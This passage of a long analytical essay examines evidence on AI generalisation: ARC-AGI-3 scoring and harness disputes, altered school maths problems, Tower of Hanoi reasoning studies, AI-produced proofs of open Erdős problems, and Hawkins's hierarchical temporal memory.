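Version 3 replaces the still grids with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, can use up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit its moves. The first level is easy, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation made the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

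The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. So the claim means that some ordinary people can solve each game at first sight, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### Scoring against human play

For each level that a model completes, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

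where *h* is the human baseline, in actions, and *a* is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when it could no longer score more than about 4% there.

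Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A cap prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for levels the model never finished.

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method makes one plausible. The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any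 AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at that time and 0.50% in the foundation's revised paper of April 2026.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of version 1 by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Base language models, which answer without extended reasoning, did worse. Developers scaled them up about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but Chollet reports that their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. An ARC puzzle is a few-shot task, so this is a direct test of the 2020 argument that few-shot learning would scale to general intelligence.

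Two other methods worked much better in 2024. One was test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering, so that its weights change for each puzzle. This brought the best competition score to 53.5%. The other was reinforcement learning that taught models to write long chains of thought. In December, OpenAI's o3, a model of this kind, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at a much higher cost, which Chollet puts at over $20,000 per puzzle but *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts at over $1,000. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per puzzle, about a 400th of o3's cost at a similar score.

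Scores started low again on version 2. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.8%, o3 at 6.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%, while several models without extended reasoning got nothing right. An NVIDIA team won that year's competition with 24%, using a 4-billion-weight model, artificial training puzzles and test-time training. Chollet wrote in his textbook that full success would require something beyond current methods of adapting at test time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1. As far as outsiders can tell, it reached those scores with more of the same methods.

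Version 3 lasted an even shorter time. When it was released in March 2026, the top score was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### The dispute about the harness

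A game takes many moves, and the harness determines what a model keeps between them. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses its private chain of thought after every action. OpenAI complained in July that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work the game out afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its early moves.

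OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much. That score can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from the harder private games.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the 55 semi-private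 games, which it uses for testing commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW made the same comparison, as it admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two models released about two months apart.

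The bottom row of the table is odd because, with the reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still adds over 60 points. Perhaps compaction accounts for most of the gain at that setting, or perhaps the model reasons in its visible replies. Either way, memory matters more here than the amount of thinking per move.

People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter result seems the fairer comparison with human testers. The Standard result is more useful for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize thinks, reasonably, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which require it to decide for itself what to write down.

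### What the models do differently

ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes on each game in a compact set of symbols for objects, positions and rules. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

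This looks a lot like the program synthesis that Chollet said was missing, but in the official tests a language model wrote the programs without a separate search engine. Chollet can say he was right about what was missing, and supporters of transformers can say that training produced it without a new architecture, assuming that Astra is still a transformer.

Reading the grids probably wasn't the main obstacle for earlier models, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its full title that perception matters more than planning. When researchers at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a hand-built harness, its score on one variant of a game rose from 0% to 97.1%, so it could read the frames well enough to win. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, which means the strategies built into it didn't carry over.

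### Money and experience

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. A solved game would cost $17.78 if every attempt succeeded, and about $69 if only two in ten did, the minimum for a game to qualify. So Astra is roughly 5 to 19 times as expensive as a person. ARC Prize estimates that the brain itself uses only 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game.

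On static puzzles, the models have probably caught up with people on price. At the same rate of pay, a person's 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle cost about $0.64. Gemini 3 Pro costs slightly less, at $0.49, but it got a quarter of the puzzles wrong. If prices for version 3 fall as they did for version 1, the remaining gap in cost between models and people won't last long.

Astra also needs less experience of each game than people do. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It now says this holds only for brute-force methods. Once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

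However, the action count includes only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's ratio also includes earlier experience, which for a language model means trillions of words and an unknown number of practice puzzles. A model that had practised on a million similar games could score 100% on version 3 and still rate poorly by his definition of intelligence. People also bring earlier experience, including with video games, but nobody could play a million of them in a lifetime.

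### Training for the format

ARC Prize believes something like this has already happened with the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the possible puzzles so densely that a "new" one would require hardly any adaptation. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Gemini 3 Deep Think solved a version 2 puzzle, it referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. These are the right ARC colours, but the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training. It could have picked this up from public web pages, though, so the colour names don't show that anyone trained it on artificial puzzles.

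Cognizant's result shows how far specialised training can go. Its transformer has only 75 million weights and learned from ARC data alone, in a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles, the same percentage as o3 on a different set. Nobody would call it generally intelligent. On version 2 it managed about 17%. (Other researchers have tested small recurrent models on ARC.)

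For version 3, the best evidence comes from Opus 5. ARC Prize credited its jump in score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than on version 3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

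So a high ARC score isn't good evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation once developers know the format. Goddard and colleagues' small transformers similarly handled every direction in space after training on more than nine-tenths of it. Version 3 is harder to cover this way because its private games are deliberately different. Its designers also rejected pairs of games as too alike if one short program could solve both. But a developer with enough money can also generate a great variety of games. A test like Ning's would give better evidence of how general Astra's ability is than another point on the leaderboard.

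### What saturation refutes

Assuming the private games didn't leak, Astra had never seen them and had to work out what the keys did and what counted as winning. It can't have been retrieving stored solutions, even if its developers trained it heavily on similar games. Chollet wrote that deep-learning models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". That is no longer true of current systems, which use chains of thought and notes. Chollet had already moved towards this view when he credited o3 with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle new problems.

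His claim about base models has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest ones still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. Pre-training bigger transformers therefore wasn't enough, as Chollet said, but the fix didn't require abandoning the transformer or adding the feedback connections of the neocortex. Most of the improvement seems to have come from letting the model write, reread its writing and learn by reinforcement which kinds of writing lead to right answers.

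OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but ARC Prize writes in its own report that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it had said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. The foundation has always described the gap between AI and people as a moving target, though critics could call a new test moving the goalposts. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 about 16 months, and version 3, if the Provider Adapter counts, less than six months.

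None of the versions tests Byrnes's main objection. The games use only concepts that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so only their combination is new. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and Byrnes already accepts that a frozen model might match what people learn in a minute. A test of his claim would need later levels that depend on concepts a person takes weeks to learn in the earlier ones.

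## From altered school problems to open problems in mathematics

A language model can get a school problem right because the same problem, or a similar one, was in its training data, but it can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Mathematics therefore lets researchers test models on problems that are less and less like their training data. Between 2024 and 2026, these tests went from altered school problems to open problems.

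### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the questions were public, so the models might have trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers.

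They also varied the difficulty of the problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the same call costs $18. Each problem in a final set contains a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

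These are some of the scores, in per cent correct:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 46.0 | 40.1 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

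Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the best models' scores. Even the larger drops in score are hard to interpret, because a score of 87 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider most of the drops statistically significant, but concede that these drops wouldn't be significant under the assumptions their critics prefer.

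Problems with two extra clauses are a better test of how models do further from their training data. On these, the smallest Gemma lost nearly nine-tenths of its correct answers, the largest lost about three-tenths, and o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought, lost none. If models only imitated solutions they had seen, large models should have lost about as much as small ones. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at those and worse at problems with two.

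The results with irrelevant clauses count more against the scaling view. Within the Gemma family, the drop from the third column to the last didn't shrink as the models got larger. Several models also still did badly when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, although these examples helped some weaker models a lot. Some of the errors may be reasonable misreadings, since school problems rarely include information that the pupil should ignore. It would help to know how schoolchildren do on the same questions. But o1-preview simply made a mistake when it took 10% off a bill because prices had been 10% lower last year, since the question gave today's prices and asked what to pay now.

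Scores for 2026 models on these questions are hard to find. In the original study, o1-preview lost about half as many points to the irrelevant clauses as GPT-4o did, so long chains of thought probably help.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

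*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others because their size can grow while the rules stay the same. Models with long chains of thought did better than ordinary ones at medium sizes, but on every puzzle their accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. With the Tower of Hanoi this started at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had most of their 64,000-token budget left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

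Some of the failures came from flaws in the test, as Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, but the test included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen also estimated that a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, the answer for 12 disks would fit within the token limit at about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks would need about 82,000, which is too many. The answer for 15 disks would need about 330,000, five times the limit.

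In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers above 12 disks, but the collapse remained. The answer for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and the model still failed at about eight disks. So Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, but output limits don't explain the collapse.

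Occasional slips might explain why DeepSeek-R1 fails on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. It solved the eight-disk puzzle on 18.2% of its attempts. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.3% of moves right (0.9933²⁵⁵ is about 0.18). At the same accuracy per move, it would succeed on 43% of attempts with seven disks and 3% with nine, and R1 did collapse at nine. A steady error rate below 1% per move can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues object that R1 collapsed even sooner when they turned off the random element in its choice of tokens. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes, and it repeats them on every attempt at the same puzzle.

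Slips can't explain the failures on River Crossing, where models couldn't solve a case with three pairs that needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of this puzzle are scarce on the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That case has an easy pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and nobody ever leaves their agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer routes work. The difficulty there lies in the search, and the number of moves is a poor measure of it.

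Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could have discovered it, since the program is a standard exercise for students. Later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system built on language models that completed more than a million steps of the puzzle without a mistake. A 20-disk tower takes 1,048,575 moves, so even a 50% chance of finishing it requires an error rate of less than one in a million per move. The engineering around a model can evidently make up for its unreliability at routine steps. Neither result is much evidence of whether a model can find a method that isn't in its training data.

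### Chain of thought on new combinations

Nobody outside the companies knew how much these puzzles differed from the models' training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on strings of letters. One of the two main operations moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the string produced by the first.

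The models got combinations from their training right 100% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, the models got 0.01% right. In these cases they wrote correct steps but gave the wrong final answer. Models were also trained to shift the alphabet and then move the letter, and tested on the opposite order. They wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because both orders lead to the same string. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights behaved similarly. Zhao and colleagues call chain of thought "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

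This is good evidence that a model can write convincing steps without using them to get its answer. It is weaker evidence about models trained on the internet. Three combinations of two operations is very little variety, and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, transformers needed thousands of different tasks before they learned a general method. Making the model larger doesn't add variety. Zhao and colleagues did see similar trends when they trained two existing language models further on their data. They also found the failure easy to fix, since a model quickly learned the new combination when it made up only 0.015% of the data in a further round of training.

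Their theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how different the test data are from the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, their theorem says that

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\Delta + \text{a sampling term}$$

When the two kinds of data don't overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B, so the theorem shows only that the model may fail, and the same would be true of any learner, including a person.

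Training by imitation may be part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares models trained to copy worked answers with models trained by reinforcement learning on whether their final answers were right. Given a new combination, the models trained to copy often produced a familiar one instead. Reinforcement learning made this error less common and helped most with problems only slightly longer than those in training.

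Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 60 as (2 + 3) × (5 + 7). The models learned to solve games with more numbers than they had trained on, and to build expressions with shapes they had never seen. They remained poor at expressions nested to the right, such as 7 × (5 + (3 × 2)), where the leftmost operation can be done only after all the others.

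In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-weight model scored 78%, compared with 58%. These results contradict the broad claim that chain of thought works only on combinations a model has already seen. But going from two problems to three is a small step, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers still know much less about how reinforcement learning affects compositional reasoning than about how other training methods do.

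### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers the setters know. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best score when the test launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A model needs only the right answer, not a proof, so it could succeed with a good guess or an argument with gaps.

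An open problem needs a proof, and someone has to check it. The need for checking became clear in October 2025, when OpenAI's vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalled the episode when OpenAI announced ten new results from Astra on 1 August 2026.

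This time the company published proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. The ten questions, which ranged from sphere packing to lattice cryptography, had been open for at least a decade. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that the Lean files contained no unproved steps and that generating the ten solutions cost about $2,000. That figure excludes failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI hadn't said how many. The article called for a set of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

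Epoch AI published a set of open problems a month later. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose from 652 that were still open. He picked those that looked hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can search hundreds of thousands of papers offline but has no internet access. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

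At up to $300 each, 68 attempts cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per success. The figures in the August announcement work out to $200 per success. The comparison is rough because the problems differ in difficulty, but it shows how much a list of successes can leave out.

The two solved problems were soon a small part of the total. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from those manuscripts. Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. OpenAI hasn't published how many problems its model failed on or what each attempt cost, so the long list of solutions is compatible with a low score within a fixed budget.

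The models can't have recalled these solutions, because none of the 68 problems had a known solution in August, and the training data of every model that Epoch AI had evaluated ended in June or earlier. Byrnes attributed success on Olympiad problems to the many published examples, but here such examples could have supplied at most the techniques, not the solutions.

### What a checked proof establishes

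Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind. For its benchmark, Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the rest, and Bloom reviewed each one. The checking program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the trusted statement, so a model can't get credit for proving something easier with a similar name.

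OpenAI's own releases have had less outside scrutiny. None of the ten August results had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them. Many of the 722 October manuscripts have Lean proofs, and according to TNW, OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The logic of the formal proofs therefore warrants high confidence. There is slightly less reason to be confident that each one settles the intended question, and much less reason to trust the manuscripts without formal proofs. A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is important.

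Mathematical research also involves choosing which problems to attempt. One of the August results was that nonsofic groups exist. A group is an abstract system of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. For decades nobody knew whether every group was sofic. According to a comment in TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two other models later proved the same result in ordinary chats. They may have had the ability before the announcement, but whoever prompted them already knew that a model could solve the problem.

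### New combinations and new concepts

In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't come up with new useful conceptual frames. Solving an open problem doesn't by itself refute this, because most good mathematics uses existing concepts in ways that nobody has tried. Évariste Galois introduced a new frame in the 1830s, when he worked out which polynomial equations can be solved by formulas with roots. To do it, he treated the rearrangements of an equation's solutions as an object in its own right, the group, and groups now appear throughout mathematics and physics.

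A problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March 2026 shows the difference. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with some subsets of those points. Every point belongs to at least one subset. You choose some of the subsets and count the points that lie in exactly one of the chosen subsets. Suppose there are three points and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Choosing either subset gives a count of two. Choosing both also gives two, because point 2 then lies in both, so no choice gives a count of three.

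With four points, some choice always gives a count of at least three, however you arrange the groups. So if the count must never exceed two, the hypergraph can have at most three points. Will Brian and Paul Larson study how this maximum grows as the permitted count rises. The open problem was to find arrangements with more points than the best ones known. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price guided the model with prompts they had developed on similar problems, and that Epoch AI confirmed the solution.

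The answer to such a problem is a recipe for arranging points into groups. The problem defines the points, the groups and the rule for counting, so a solver can succeed by combining them better than anyone has before. This is original work that years of human effort hadn't produced, but it doesn't require a new concept. Finding a nonsofic group is similar in one respect, because people had already defined what the model had to find.

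A different Erdős problem is harder to classify. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Both the branch and the problem were old, so this was also a combination. But some of the best concepts began as combinations. Descartes joined algebra to geometry by describing points with pairs of numbers, and coordinates have been a basic concept ever since. If mathematicians keep using the link between the two fields for years, it will be hard to argue that it isn't a new conceptual frame.

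Mathematicians have become much more impressed since March, but mostly with the models' results and their effect on mathematicians' work. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". His view is compatible with Byrnes's.

Better evidence against Byrnes would be a definition that first appeared in a model's proof and that mathematicians then used in their own problems. Even if a model has already produced such a definition, its adoption could take a while. Galois's main work was only published in 1846, fourteen years after his death. Byrnes's larger claim, that models can't keep building new concepts on earlier new ones for years, needs an even longer test. Bloom chose his 68 problems so that solving one wouldn't immediately settle another. This makes the benchmark fair, but a model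 could solve all 68 without ever building on its own discoveries.

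## Hierarchical temporal memory and the Thousand Brains Project

hogwash9 conceded in 2020 that scaling *efficiently* to general intelligence would take something closer to the neocortex, and gave hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) as the example. HTM is a working algorithm, so it can be judged by its results. HTM and its successor, Monty, learn quickly and forget little, but only on narrow tasks, and neither has come anywhere near language or general reasoning.

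Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, set out his theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), describing the neocortex as a memory that constantly predicts sensory input. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), host Doug Burger recalls the book's example of a basement staircase where one step has always been a few inches off. If you fix the step, you nearly fall the next time you go down because your brain still predicts the old height, but by the fourth trip you hardly notice the change.

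Hawkins started the company Numenta in 2005 to work out the algorithms of the neocortex and apply them to AI. His long-time colleague Subutai Ahmad says on the podcast that the work has taken longer than any of them expected.

### Sparse patterns

HTM represents each input by switching on a few cells in a large population. The resulting pattern is called a sparse distributed representation. It is distributed because no single cell stands for anything by itself.

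A common setting is 40 active cells out of 2,048. Each active cell in one random pattern has a 40/2,048 chance of being active in another, so two random patterns share 40 × 40/2,048, or about 0.8, cells on average. Hawkins and Ahmad (2015), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, give a formula for the chance of a larger accidental overlap. Suppose a detector watches *s* particular cells and responds when at least θ of them are active. If *a* out of *n* cells are active at random, the chance of a false match is

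$$\sum_{b=\theta}^{s} \frac{\binom{s}{b}\binom{n-s}{a-b}}{\binom{n}{a}}$$

A detector that watches 40 of 2,048 cells and has a threshold of 10 can recognise its pattern with three-quarters of those 40 cells missing. If 40 of the 2,048 cells are active at random, the chance of a false match is about 1.4 in a billion.

Hawkins and Ahmad think that real neurons contain many such detectors. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections (synapses) along its branches (dendrites). When 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on a dendrite are active together, they set off a local electrical spike. In their example, 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active and a stretch of dendrite has synapses to ten of them. If all ten must be active to set off a spike, the chance of a false match is 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. If the stretch has synapses to 20 of the active cells and still needs only ten, it can recognise the pattern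 with half of those 20 cells inactive. Hawkins and Ahmad put the chance of a false match at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ here, but their formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible.

At 20 synapses per pattern, a neuron with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up all its inputs and so detects roughly one pattern. The formula assumes random patterns, but similar inputs share cells by design, so confusion between similar things is much more likely than the formula predicts.

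### The spatial pooler

The part of HTM that turns an input into a sparse pattern is the spatial pooler. Its cells form small groups called mini-columns, and all the cells in a mini-column respond to the same input. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, describe the version they tested. It works roughly like this:

1. Software encodes the input, such as the number of taxi passengers in the past half hour, as a string of ones and zeros.
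2. Each mini-column has synapses to a random selection of these bits and counts how many of its connected bits are on.
3. The 2% of mini-columns with the highest counts become active.
4. The active mini-columns strengthen their synapses to bits that were on and weaken the others, so they respond more readily to similar inputs.

Each synapse has a value between 0 and 1, called its permanence, and counts as connected only when that value is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and each learning step adds 0.1, a synapse at 0.45 becomes connected after one step. Further increases make the connection harder to lose but don't strengthen its signal.

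### Temporal memory

The active mini-columns indicate what the current input is. The cells within them indicate what came before it. This second part of the algorithm, the temporal memory, repeats these steps:

1. The cells that are active now send signals sideways to other cells. If enough of these signals reach one dendrite of a cell, that cell becomes primed. It doesn't fire yet, but it predicts that it soon will.
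2. The next input arrives, and the spatial pooler activates the matching mini-columns.
3. If an active mini-column contains primed cells, they fire first and keep the others quiet.
4. If it contains none, all its cells fire. This burst of activity means that nothing predicted the input.

Suppose the network sees the sequences ABCD and XBCY many times. To predict what follows C, it has to remember whether the sequence started with A or X. At first every letter is unexpected, so all the cells in its mini-columns fire. With practice, some B cells (B′) form synapses to the A cells, and others (B″) form synapses to the X cells. Some C cells (C′) then connect to B′ and others (C″) to B″. Both sets of C cells are in the same mini-columns, because the input is the same. After learning, the network does this:

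| Input so far | Cells that fire for the last letter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B′ | C′ |
| A, B, C | C′ | D |
| X, B | B″ | C″ |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y |
| B, with nothing before it | all the B cells | C′ and C″ |
| B, C, with nothing before them | C′ and C″ | D and Y |

The network needs several repetitions to learn to distinguish B after X from B after A. If it has learned only ABCD, the first B after an X causes a burst that includes B′, the cells that represent B after A. The network then predicts C′ and later D, as if the sequence had started with A.

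Because the patterns are sparse, the network can hold dozens of predictions at once with little risk of confusing them. Each step also takes about the same amount of computation however long the history is, whereas attention compares the current position with all the earlier ones. But HTM easily loses earlier context. If A is followed by an unfamiliar Q and then C, the network hasn't predicted C, so all the C cells fire and it predicts both D and Y. The A two steps earlier would have shown which was right, and a transformer can still attend to that A, even thousands of tokens later.

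### Learning without backpropagation

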